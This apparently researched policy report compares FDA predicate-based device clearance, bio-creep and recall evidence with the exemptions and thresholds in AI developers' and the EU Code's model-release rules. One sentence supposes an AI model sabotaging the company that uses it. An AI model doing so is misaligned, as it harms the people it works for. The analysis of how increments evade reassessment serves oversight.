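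The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies similar reasoning to theft. Developers normally have to protect a model's parameters, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The Code lifts this security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The exemption works well if one model is weaker in every respect. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, such as designing viruses. A developer that relied only on general benchmarks could miss this.

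### When withholding a model prevents harm

Suppose criminals who want help with cyberattacks can already get it from a free model. A developer that withholds an equally capable model prevents few attacks, if any. It also denies the model to legitimate users and gives up income that could pay for safety research.

This argument depends on the two models being equal in practice. If the free model is hard to run, or the rival's safeguards block most harmful requests, an easier or less restricted model could still help many more criminals. The argument is also weaker for harm that a model causes by acting on its own. If a model might sabotage the company that uses it, the existence of another unreliable model does not protect that company.

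Total risk can rise even when the marginal risk of each model is estimated accurately. Suppose all the AI models in use create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Three developers each agree to release a model only if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. Each releases two models, and every model adds exactly that amount. After six releases the annual risk is 2.2%, more than double the starting level, although every developer has followed its rule. A fixed limit of 1.5% on total annual risk would have stopped the third release, which raised the total from 1.4% to 1.6%.

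The developers may not even see an increase of 0.2 points. Suppose two of them have equally capable models, and releasing either would raise the annual risk from 1% to 3%. Releasing the second would add almost nothing, because criminals could already use the first. If each developer expects the other to release its model, each can conclude that its own marginal risk is close to zero. Both then release their models, and the risk triples. It would have stayed at 1% if both had held back, but neither developer could keep it there alone.

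A new medical device that is as safe as its predicate is less likely to increase total harm than an AI model that is as safe as earlier models, because the device mostly replaces its predicate. A patient who needs one artificial hip receives either the new implant or the old one. A new AI model can attract new users and new uses while the earlier models remain available. The FDA can also remove a dangerous predicate from the market, but nobody can reliably withdraw an AI model once its developers have released its parameters for download.

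Developers could show the total increase in risk by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date. In the example with three developers, the sixth report would show a rise of 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.2. But the developer of the sixth model could fairly object that most of the rise came from other companies' models. Under a limit on total risk, developers must therefore agree, or a regulator must decide, who may release a model when there is room for only one more.

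## Whether small permitted differences add up

In the example of three AI developers, total risk more than doubled even though everyone followed the rule. A single company's updates can drift in the same way, because no finite test can show that two products perform exactly alike, so every comparison has to accept some difference. The law requires a device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but a reviewer who sees a small shortfall in the data often cannot tell whether it is real or due to chance. If the FDA clears the device, the next manufacturer can use it as a predicate.

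### How bio-creep works

Drug researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials. When a treatment for a deadly disease already exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. The new drug may be easier to take or have fewer side effects, and regulators may accept a slightly smaller benefit in return. The largest loss of benefit they will accept is called the non-inferiority margin. Researchers calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the difference between the drugs, and the new drug passes if even the worst value in that range is within the margin.

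Suppose a program that reads scans has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90 of every 100 cases of a disease, and the margin is two percentage points. An update with a sensitivity of 88% could pass. If the regulator compares the next update with that version, 86% could pass, and after ten updates sensitivity could fall to 70%. The program would then miss 30 cases in 100 instead of 10, although every update had met the rule. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep. If the regulator instead compares every update with the first version, no update with a sensitivity below 88% could pass.

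A fall to 70% is unlikely if the tests are sound, because an update that is worse by the whole margin passes only one time in 40 at the usual error rate of 2.5%. But with enough test data, an update that is one point worse will nearly always pass, and ten such updates would lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad product will pass. If each test has a probability α of passing a product that should fail, the chance that at least one of n such products passes is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, assuming the tests are independent. For 20 bad updates, that is about 40% at an error rate of 2.5% and 64% at 5%. Software makers can produce 20 candidate updates far more easily than drug companies can produce 20 drugs.

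Careless testing also favours the new product. When participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups' results become more alike, which can hide the new drug's inferiority. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

Some margins are ratios, which compound over successive comparisons. A review of cardiology trials, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, found that comparisons of coronary stents or implantable valves often had relative margins above 1.5. It warned of bio-creep if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. If 4% of patients have a complication with the first stent and each new generation is allowed 1.5 times the previous rate, the permitted rate three generations later is 13.5%.

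### How often it happens in drug trials

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) reports simulations of series of 11 trials, run to find out when bio-creep occurs. The first trial in each series compared an effective drug with a placebo. Each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one, and the new drug had to keep at least half of the older drug's effect. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times.

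Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. In the scenario described most fully, where new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, an ineffective drug was approved in 0.6% of the series and a harmful one in none.

The results were worse when the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell steadily, from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Ineffective drugs were then accepted in up to 16.3% of series and harmful ones in up to 4.9%. The analysis still assumed that the older drug had the benefit shown in earlier trials, so matching it looked like stronger evidence that a new drug worked than it was.

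Two other findings are relevant to software. In one scenario with a shrinking share of suitable patients, no ineffective drugs passed when the quality of new drugs varied around a fixed level. When it varied around the quality of the latest standard drug instead, ineffective drugs passed in 23% of series, even with the correct statistical method. Software updates resemble the second case, because developers usually build each version from the one before. A series was also more likely to end badly if the first trial had overestimated the first drug's benefit, because every later comparison relied on that estimate.

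A manufacturer's choice of comparator made little difference under stable conditions, the only ones in which the researchers tested it. Results were similar whether the comparator was always the approved drug that made it easiest for a useless drug to pass or the one with the best estimated effect.

Evidence from real trials is mixed. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 non-inferiority trials. If 69% of new treatments entering such trials were worse than the existing ones, which they considered a moderately pessimistic assumption, an average of 52% of those that passed would still be worse, so the margins would filter out only some of the worse treatments. But in an earlier analysis from the same Freiburg group, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach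 (2011) found that new treatments in 63 completed trials were slightly better on average. They concluded that a general decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

These findings are compatible because the margin only limits how far quality may fall, and whether it falls depends on what manufacturers submit. One remedy, which *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs, is to base the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials instead of only on the latest comparison.

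### A simulation of updates to medical software

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI under a protocol agreed in advance, but did not specify how to decide which updates to accept. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested several possible policies in simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019).

At each step, a manufacturer proposes a new version, which may be better or worse than the current one. The protocol tests the new version on newly collected patient data, then approves it, rejects it or waits for more data. In all but the last simulation, the patient population stays the same.

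#### What counts as an acceptable update

The researchers measured each version's sensitivity and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies. Let m(f) be the performance of the reference version f on one of these measures, and ε the margin. A new version f′ is an acceptable update if:

- m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure;
- m(f′) > m(f) on at least one measure.

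With a margin of five points, a program with 76% sensitivity and 82% specificity could replace one with 80% on both measures. A version with 74% sensitivity and 90% specificity would not qualify, because its sensitivity is six points lower than the original's.

Requiring an improvement on one measure does not prevent bio-creep. The manufacturer could move from 76% sensitivity and 82% specificity to 78% on each, since sensitivity rises by two points and specificity falls by only four. Both updates are acceptable, but the final version is worse than the original on both measures.

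#### The policies and their error rates

The researchers compared six policies. The two simplest were to keep the first version permanently and to approve every update. Two others required each update to pass a test with a 5% error rate. One compared the update with the latest approved version, and the other compared it with the first version.

The remaining two policies are stricter and require a new version to be an acceptable update to every version approved so far. A "bad approval" is the approval of a version that does not actually meet this requirement. The protocol tests the candidate against the oldest version first and stops as soon as the candidate fails a test.

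One of the strict policies limits the "bad approval count", the expected number of bad approvals within a recent period. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 steps. The protocol treats this limit as a budget. Each candidate's tests use up part of it, and that part becomes available again once the tests are old enough. Dividing the budget equally among 15 candidates would allow an error rate of about 1.3% each. If the period were unlimited, the budget would never refill and approvals would eventually almost stop.

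The other strict policy tolerates more mistakes if the product is clearly improving. It designates some approved versions as "benchmarks", which must be better than the previous benchmark with no margin for decline. It then limits two ratios:

- bad approvals ÷ (1 + number of new benchmarks);
- bad benchmarks ÷ (1 + number of new benchmarks).

More exactly, it limits the expected value of each ratio's numerator divided by the expected value of its denominator. Every new benchmark increases the budget for further tests. The researchers did not use the number of approvals in the denominator because a manufacturer could inflate it by alternating between two versions, each an acceptable update to the other.

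#### Results

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of five percentage points on both measures. In the first, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The third simulated a manufacturer that retrained the same type of model on a growing dataset. In the fourth, every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures.

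The table gives sensitivity; the results for specificity were similar in most cases.

| Policy | Gradual decline: final | Rise, then fluctuation: final | Retraining: average over time | Large improvements: average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
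| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Limit the bad approval count | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Limit the two ratios | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

Under gradual decline, comparison with the latest version let sensitivity fall from about 0.79 to 0.715. Comparison with the first version kept it at about 0.78, as did both strict policies.

When quality rose and then fluctuated, comparing candidates with the first version worked less well than comparing them with the latest. By the end of the rise, the product was much better than the original, so later versions could lose most of the gain and still pass. Comparison with the first version led to about 43 approvals, against about four for comparison with the latest. Both strict policies avoided the problem because they also compared each candidate with the best versions approved so far.

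The strict policies delayed improvements. When every step brought a large improvement, these policies ended at the same level as comparison with the latest version, but their average sensitivity was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower. In the retraining simulation, where most updates were good, approving everything gave an average of 0.922, far above every policy that involved testing. Patients would have benefited from faster approval, but a regulator cannot know in advance that a manufacturer's updates will be good.

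The strict policies failed when the ranking of versions kept changing. In one test, each proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, so the protocol sometimes approved a proposal because it was temporarily better. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the unchanged first version. Part of this gap depends on when the simulation stopped, since performance rose and fell in cycles. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was 2.5 percentage points.

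All the policies also require prompt information about which answers were correct. Feng and colleagues noted that the manufacturer of a blood test meant to detect cancer early might have to wait up to 30 months for diagnoses, and that the test result could change what patients and doctors do.

### When conditions change

Keeping an old version has risks too, because patients and medical practice change. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), found that no fixed policy performed best in every situation. Repeated testing worked well when conditions were stable, but badly when they shifted just after each approval. A policy designed for hostile conditions handled those shifts well but did badly when conditions were stable.

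Feng therefore combined several approval policies and gave more weight to those that had recently made fewer errors. The software could also abstain from a prediction, for a fixed penalty, when no available version was reliable enough. Feng proved that if conditions do not change too abruptly, the manufacturer can set up the method so that average losses stay within a chosen margin of the penalty for abstaining. In simulations, a combination of 12 policies matched or beat the best of four fixed policies in all four situations.

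Feng also tested the method on predicting which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records of more than 40,000 patients from 2009 to 2019. The first model's average loss, a measure of its errors, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every retrained model brought the average loss over the period down to 0.075, and the combined method brought it to about 0.08. When the task was to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, an unchanged model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

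An old reference can become less reliable even if nobody alters it. If a regulator compares an update's score with the first version's original score, some of the difference may come from changed conditions. Testing both versions on current data avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the first version is still good enough.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes to a device in advance. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it submits a device for review. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new 510(k), even if they would normally need one. This applies to a cleared device only if it is safe and effective without the changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate.

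The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, asks makers of AI-enabled devices for three things:

- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each change must meet;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker of stroke-detection software might plan to retrain it every three months on new scans. The plan could allow a new version only if its sensitivity and specificity stayed above fixed levels. The guidance recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, which makes a manufacturer less likely to mistake memorisation of the training data for improvement.

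The law also restricts the use of updated versions as predicates. If a manufacturer changes its software ten times under a plan, a competitor must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed before those changes, not with the tenth update. A new chain of predicates therefore cannot start from a version with ten unreviewed changes.

The law does not specify a margin or how to correct for repeated tests, so the protection depends largely on the criteria in each plan. The law also does not prevent chains of comparisons between separately cleared devices. An updated version that receives a new 510(k) clearance can presumably serve as a predicate.

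### The radiology petition

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. According to the FDA's public notice, the petition covered four types of product that help doctors detect or diagnose disease in images or decide which scans to read first. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, a manufacturer with at least one cleared product of this kind could have launched similar ones without a new submission. Manufacturers would have monitored them after launch.

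The FDA refused the exemption request on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring products already on the market. The proposal had drawn more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

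The agency's main argument was that one clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop the next product safely. A program that detects possible tumours needs different tests from one that estimates how likely a known lump is to be cancer. The FDA had also looked at every 510(k) it cleared over several years for one category of this software. It had put each one on hold during review, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market.

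The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety, because they see the images themselves. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis may not be available until after the software has contributed to a mistake. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether a suspicious area is cancer. A small rise in missed cancers would be even harder to notice, since no single case would reveal it.

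Harrison.ai answered in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that it had never aimed to reduce safeguards and that American patients were worse off because other countries had access to more comprehensive software. That harm may be real, but the exemption would have removed the FDA's check on each new difference. The agency instead pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, under which it reviews the limits on future changes in advance.

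### Three AI releases, each below the limit

For frontier AI models, the main worry is that dangerous capabilities will increase. The permitted difference is the increase a developer accepts before another full assessment. Anthropic's former limit was a fourfold increase in effective compute, and because this is a ratio, successive increases multiply.

Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then releases B, C and D, each with 3.9 times the effective compute of the one before. The table shows what happens under a fourfold limit with two different reference models.

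| Model | Effective compute relative to A | If the reference is the previous release | If the reference is the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Fully assessed | Fully assessed |
| B | 3.9 | 3.9 times A: exempt | 3.9 times A: exempt |
| C | 15.2 | 3.9 times B: exempt | 15.2 times A: full assessment |
| D | 59.3 | 3.9 times C: exempt | 3.9 times C: exempt |

If each of three steps is just under fourfold, the total increase is just under 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 times. Effective compute is only a rough guide to capability, but few people would call a model with almost 64 times as much a minor update. A lower limit only delays the problem. If each release must have less than twice the effective compute of the last, six releases can still add up to almost 64 times.

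Comparing each new AI model with the last fully assessed one keeps small differences from adding up unchecked, because it limits how far capability can rise before the developer assesses it again. Unlike comparison with the first version of a medical device, it does not limit how much worse the product can ever become. Model C may be far more dangerous than model A, and the developer still has to decide whether that danger is acceptable.

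### Which AI rules prevent it

| Rule | Reference or trigger | Can many small increases escape a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Last fully assessed model | Only up to a fourfold increase or six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Models in the latest Risk Report | Only until the total becomes "significant" or the next report appears |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every model whose relevant risks it has analysed publicly | Possibly, until the next Risk Report |
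| EU Code of Practice | A model that completed the full process or predates the Code | Probably not |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An unexpectedly large increase | Yes, for incremental updates, if each increase is expected |

Anthropic's version 2.2 gave the clearest protection against small changes adding up. It resembled an arrangement that Feng and colleagues suggested for medical software, in which updates are approved automatically under a protocol and experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years. Anthropic's interval was six months.

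Version 3.4 leaves more room for drift. Suppose Anthropic releases five small updates between two Risk Reports, each with a system card that analyses the relevant risks. Each model can then become a reference for the next, and none has to be "significantly more capable" than its reference. This does little harm if every card contains a thorough analysis, but a card may rely mainly on similarity to the previous model, whose own card relied on similarity to the one before. The next Risk Report should end such a series, because it has to cover all publicly available models.

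Under the EU Code, a model that used the exemption probably cannot serve as a reference for a later model, which would prevent chains of comparisons. If the AI Office allowed it, each model could add a "minor" increase in capability to that of the model before it.

OpenAI's rule depends on what the company expects, so ten updates could each bring the gain its staff had predicted, and none would count as unexpectedly large. This gap in the rule applies only to updates the company classes as incremental.

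A fixed reference also makes small changes easier to detect as they add up. Claude Opus 4 solved 16 of 35 hacking challenges and Opus 4.1 solved 18. If each challenge is an independent trial, two equally capable models would differ by two or more challenges over half the time. Suppose four more updates each solved two more challenges than the model before. No single update's gain could be distinguished from chance, but the last model would solve 26, ten more than Opus 4. Equally capable models would differ by ten or more only about 2% of the time.

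However, the last fully assessed model is not always the right reference for safeguards. Opus 4 responded harmfully to 2.73% of requests that violated Anthropic's usage policy, and Opus 4.1 to 1.24%. A later model at 2.7% would pass a comparison with Opus 4, although it would give more than twice as many harmful responses as Opus 4.1. The simulated medical software lost its earlier gains in the same way. To prevent such losses, a developer would have to compare dangerous capabilities with those of the last fully assessed model, and safeguards with the best it has achieved so far.

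## Whether faulty predicates lead to faulty successors

Requiring every product to match its reference exactly would prevent gradual decline, but a hidden fault in the first product could still pass to its successors. Critics of the 510(k) pathway often cite metal hip implants and surgical mesh as examples. Researchers have used recall records to find out whether devices with faulty predicates fail more often than others.

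### A metal hip with 95 ancestors

An artificial hip has a ball on a stem anchored in the thigh bone and a cup that lines the socket in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, the ball and cup both have metal surfaces. The FDA had placed these implants in Class III, and Congress had intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval (PMA). But the law let older types in that class use the 510(k) pathway until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required PMA. At the end of 2012, 19 types, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use the 510(k) pathway.

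One of them was DePuy's ASR XL. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA files to trace its chain of predicates back more than five decades, and found 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 balls and sleeves. A manufacturer could claim equivalence to pieces of earlier devices, so a new hip could have a combination of features that no single predicate had. The pathway also allowed comparison with devices that were no longer used because patients had done badly with them.

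The last step in the chain was a small change to the product. According to Innolitics' *K080991*, a summary of the FDA's file, DePuy's submission added cups 64 to 70 mm across, and balls to fit them, to an existing ASR line. The company relied on similarities in design and materials and supplied no clinical data. The FDA cleared the device in July 2008. The comparison could show that the new sizes resembled the earlier ones, but not that the earlier ones lasted.

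In September 2008 Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing the ASR XL at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". By 2010 the registry for England and Wales had found that about 13% of patients with the implant needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled it worldwide that year. In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

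Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the Australian data showed a difference after nine months, as RAPS reported. This is plausible, because a fault that affects about one patient in eight is common enough for an ordinary trial to detect if researchers follow patients for long enough.

### Surgical mesh, from hernias to the pelvic floor

Surgical mesh is a sheet of synthetic or biological material that supports weakened tissue. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues started with two early products, searched FDA records for every later device whose clearance depended on them, and found 61.

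The chain began with Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954. In 1996 the FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling, a treatment for urinary incontinence in women. Its predicate was Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. Two more slings followed in 1997 and 1998, and manufacturers later sold mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder or uterus press into the vagina. Most later products were made of polypropylene rather than polyester, and they differed in pore size and weave.

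Boston Scientific's sling was sold only briefly and left the market after complications increased, but the clearance of later meshes still depended on it, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*.

Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of the 61 devices. The first randomised trials of mesh products appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. In guidance from 1999, the FDA asked manufacturers how much force a mesh could withstand before it tore or burst, but not how it stood up to repeated strain. Little was known at the time about what a mesh would have to withstand in the pelvic floor.

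Trials of mesh for pelvic organ prolapse showed both benefits and harms. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a trial of 389 women in which treatment succeeded in 61% of those who received mesh and 35% of those repaired with only their own tissue. But a 2016 review of the trials found that women with mesh were 2.4 times as likely as those without it to need another operation for a pelvic floor problem. About 8% of women with mesh needed one because the mesh had become exposed. *Transvaginal mesh failure* (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 100,000 legal cases over mesh were under way by late 2017.

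The hip and the mesh failed for different reasons. DePuy's new hip sizes repeated a design that was already failing in patients. Mersilene mesh may have worked well in hernias, and the evidence on slings for incontinence is fairly reassuring. The mistake with prolapse mesh was to assume that experience in one part of the body would apply to another, and a rule excluding every faulty predicate would not have prevented it.

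In 2012 the FDA issued 119 orders for safety studies of mesh already on the market. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the product instead, and in 26 it dropped the use in question. Only 11 orders led to studies, which the companies combined into seven, and none had reported results by March 2017. The FDA moved prolapse mesh into Class III in January 2016. Heneghan disclosed that he was an expert witness in a lawsuit over a medical device, but others can check the clearances and orders in public records.

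#### Recalled meshes in the family tree

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the ancestors of the 77 meshes of all kinds that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors over seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with known predicates, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three products that their makers had recalled because of serious flaws in design or materials.

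Those three products had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. One had 24 descendants. The three do not include ProteGen, which had 103 descendants in the same network. Zargar and Carr did not show that any of the 12 new meshes had the same flaw as its recalled ancestor, and they acknowledged that inherited flaws are hard to measure.

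### Recalls across all types of device

Two studies published in *JAMA* on the same day in January 2023 looked for a pattern beyond individual families of devices.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. That percentage alone does not show that such predicates are dangerous, because the sample includes only recalled devices.

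The researchers also found that manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 new ones, and that 50 of the 104 had at least one successor with a Class I recall. Successors of recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as successors of similar predicates that had no such recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall. The researchers used a program to extract each device's predicates from public documents and checked whether those predicates had ongoing recalls.

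| Ongoing recalls among a device's predicates | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| None | 93.9% |
| One | 4.3% |
| Two | 1.0% |
| Three or more | 0.8% |

Devices in the last group were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those in the first (95% interval 2.8 to 15.8). For a typical device, that would raise the risk from about 11% to just over 20%. The last group is small, however, with fewer than 300 devices.

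Everhart and colleagues also found that devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls. When a device's newest predicate was one standard deviation older, the chance of a recall was 0.78 percentage points lower. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, an earlier analysis for the Institute of Medicine, also found that recalled devices tended to have newer predicates. There has been more time to discover an older predicate's faults, which would explain the result. But older predicates may also be more common among simple products that rarely fail. Either way, the finding gives little support to the FDA's 2018 plan to push manufacturers towards newer predicates.

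Kadakia's team called for safeguards against the use of problematic predicates, while Everhart's thought regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules, as MedTech Dive reported. Everhart suggested that manufacturers should at least disclose more. According to the University of Minnesota, manufacturers do not have to tell the FDA when a predicate has an ongoing recall.

### How few clearances end in a serious recall

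Defenders of the pathway point out that serious recalls are rare. In *A Delicate Balance*, Hall (2011) calculated that 99.55% of 510(k) submissions did not lead to a Class I recall. A foundation with no stake in the device industry paid for the research, though Hall advised a coalition concerned with the 510(k) process and ran a small device company.

Two months before that testimony, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen had published *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), which gave a very different impression. They examined 113 high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found that 80 of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k) and only 21 (19%) through PMA. They called for reform.

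*Legislators put FDA in the hot seat over device approval process* (Deshchenko, 2011) reports Hall's objections to the study. The FDA received more than 3,000 510(k) submissions a year but only 20 to 40 PMA applications, so most recalls were bound to involve 510(k) devices. The study also ignored the causes of the recalls, more than half of which arose after the device went on sale. And a serious recall does not prove that a device belonged in a higher class. A tongue depressor contaminated with deadly bacteria would need a Class I recall, but nobody would demand a clinical trial of tongue depressors.

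Hall was right about the arithmetic. If 510(k) devices make up about 99% of applications and 71% of serious recalls, those figures do not show that 510(k) devices are riskier than PMA devices. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, made the comparison properly by taking each device that reached the market from 2008 to 2017 and following it until the end of 2019.

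| | 510(k) devices | PMA devices |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

PMA is not necessarily the weaker review, because PMA devices are by definition the most dangerous ones, and the FDA and their makers watch them more closely after approval. But the result does show that a full review leaves many faults undiscovered. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that Mooghali and colleagues found the same in 193 PMA devices approved from 2014 to 2023. More than a third had a serious recall, typically 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main clinical studies had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months.

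Recent recall rates for 510(k) devices are similar to the older ones. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 11.1% of the 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 had been recalled.

#### What the low rate leaves out

The ASR hip does not appear in Hall's figures. Its worldwide recall came in 2010, after the period Hall studied, and the FDA put it in Class II, as Dhawan and colleagues point out. The sterilisation device Essure left the market without any recall. Hall noted "remarkably few" Class I recalls in orthopaedics and in obstetrics and gynaecology, and took this as evidence against critics who had cited those fields. But the metal hip and the prolapse mesh belong to those fields, so a field can have few Class I recalls even when its devices have harmed many thousands of patients.

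Other recalls involve little danger. In 2025 a company recalled two laser units because a label lacked the word "DANGER". A recall also doesn't always remove a product from use. Doctors kept implanting Abbott's MitraClip heart device after its Class I recall in 2016, according to KFF Health News' *The FDA Calls Them ‘Recalls’*.

### Whether the predicate is the cause

A successor can fail because it copied a fault, but it can also fail for reasons that it merely shares with its predicate.

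Product type is one such reason. Hall found that automatic defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 28% of all Class I recalls, and the predicate for an infusion pump is normally another infusion pump. Suppose the FDA clears 1,000 pumps and 1,000 sutures, each with one predicate of the same type. Manufacturers recall 20% of pumps and 2% of sutures, and a predicate's recall has no effect on its successor. Of the 220 devices with a recalled predicate, 200 are pumps, so manufacturers will recall about 18% of this group, compared with about 10% of the other 1,780 devices. A recalled predicate appears to multiply the risk of recall by 1.8, although no fault has passed from one device to the next. If only one device in 20 were a pump, the risk would appear to triple.

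Kadakia and colleagues reduced this problem by using matched controls, but matching removes only the differences that researchers match on. A shared manufacturer is harder to adjust for. Companies often cite their own earlier products, and a company with poor quality control may make both the old and new devices badly. Maisel found that 34.2% of recalled devices had entered the market through a type of 510(k) reserved for changes to a company's own product, compared with 22.3% of devices without a recall.

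Reporting could also explain part of the link. Doctors are more likely to notice problems with a device they use often, and a widely used device is also an attractive predicate. Once a manufacturer recalls it, hospitals and the FDA may look for the same problem in similar products and find faults that would otherwise have gone unreported.

The causes of recalls matter too, because a new device can inherit a poor design but not a mistake on someone else's production line. Maisel reported these causes for 510(k) recalls:

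| Cause | Share of recalls |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 28.8% |
| Design | 28.4% |
| Materials or components | 16.3% |
| Poorly controlled changes to the product or its production | 11.9% |
| Employee error | 7.1% |
| Other | 7.5% |

Design faults and some faults in materials can pass from a predicate to its successor. The two categories make up about 45% of recalls, so inheritance is possible in a large minority of cases, but how often it happens is unknown. The 6.4-fold risk is for any later Class I recall, whether the successor had its predicate's fault or a new one.

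In an interview with Schmitt (2023), published as *Expert*, Eric Henry of the law firm King & Spalding objected that manufacturers usually correct the problem behind a recall, so a later device may copy the corrected version. He still advised companies to monitor their predicates for safety problems after their own products go on sale, which is sensible even if devices inherit only some faults.

A ban on recalled predicates would have a limited effect, because many are recalled only after the FDA has cleared the next device. Only about a quarter of the recalled predicates in the Kadakia study had been recalled before that clearance, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. A ban would also do little about a badly run factory, because the company could cite a different predicate and repeat its mistakes.

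The evidence supports using a predicate's record as a warning sign, as the algorithm of Zhalechian and colleagues did. It is weaker for the claim that faulty predicates are a major cause of faulty successors, though the ASR hip shows that a fault can be inherited. A 6.4-fold increase in the nine-year rate of 0.9% that Dubin and colleagues found would give a risk of just under 6%, so most successors would still not have a serious recall.

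#### Recalls of medical AI

Researchers matched 950 AI-enabled devices to FDA records and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls, TechTarget reported. Most of the recalls came soon after clearance and involved products without clinical validation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

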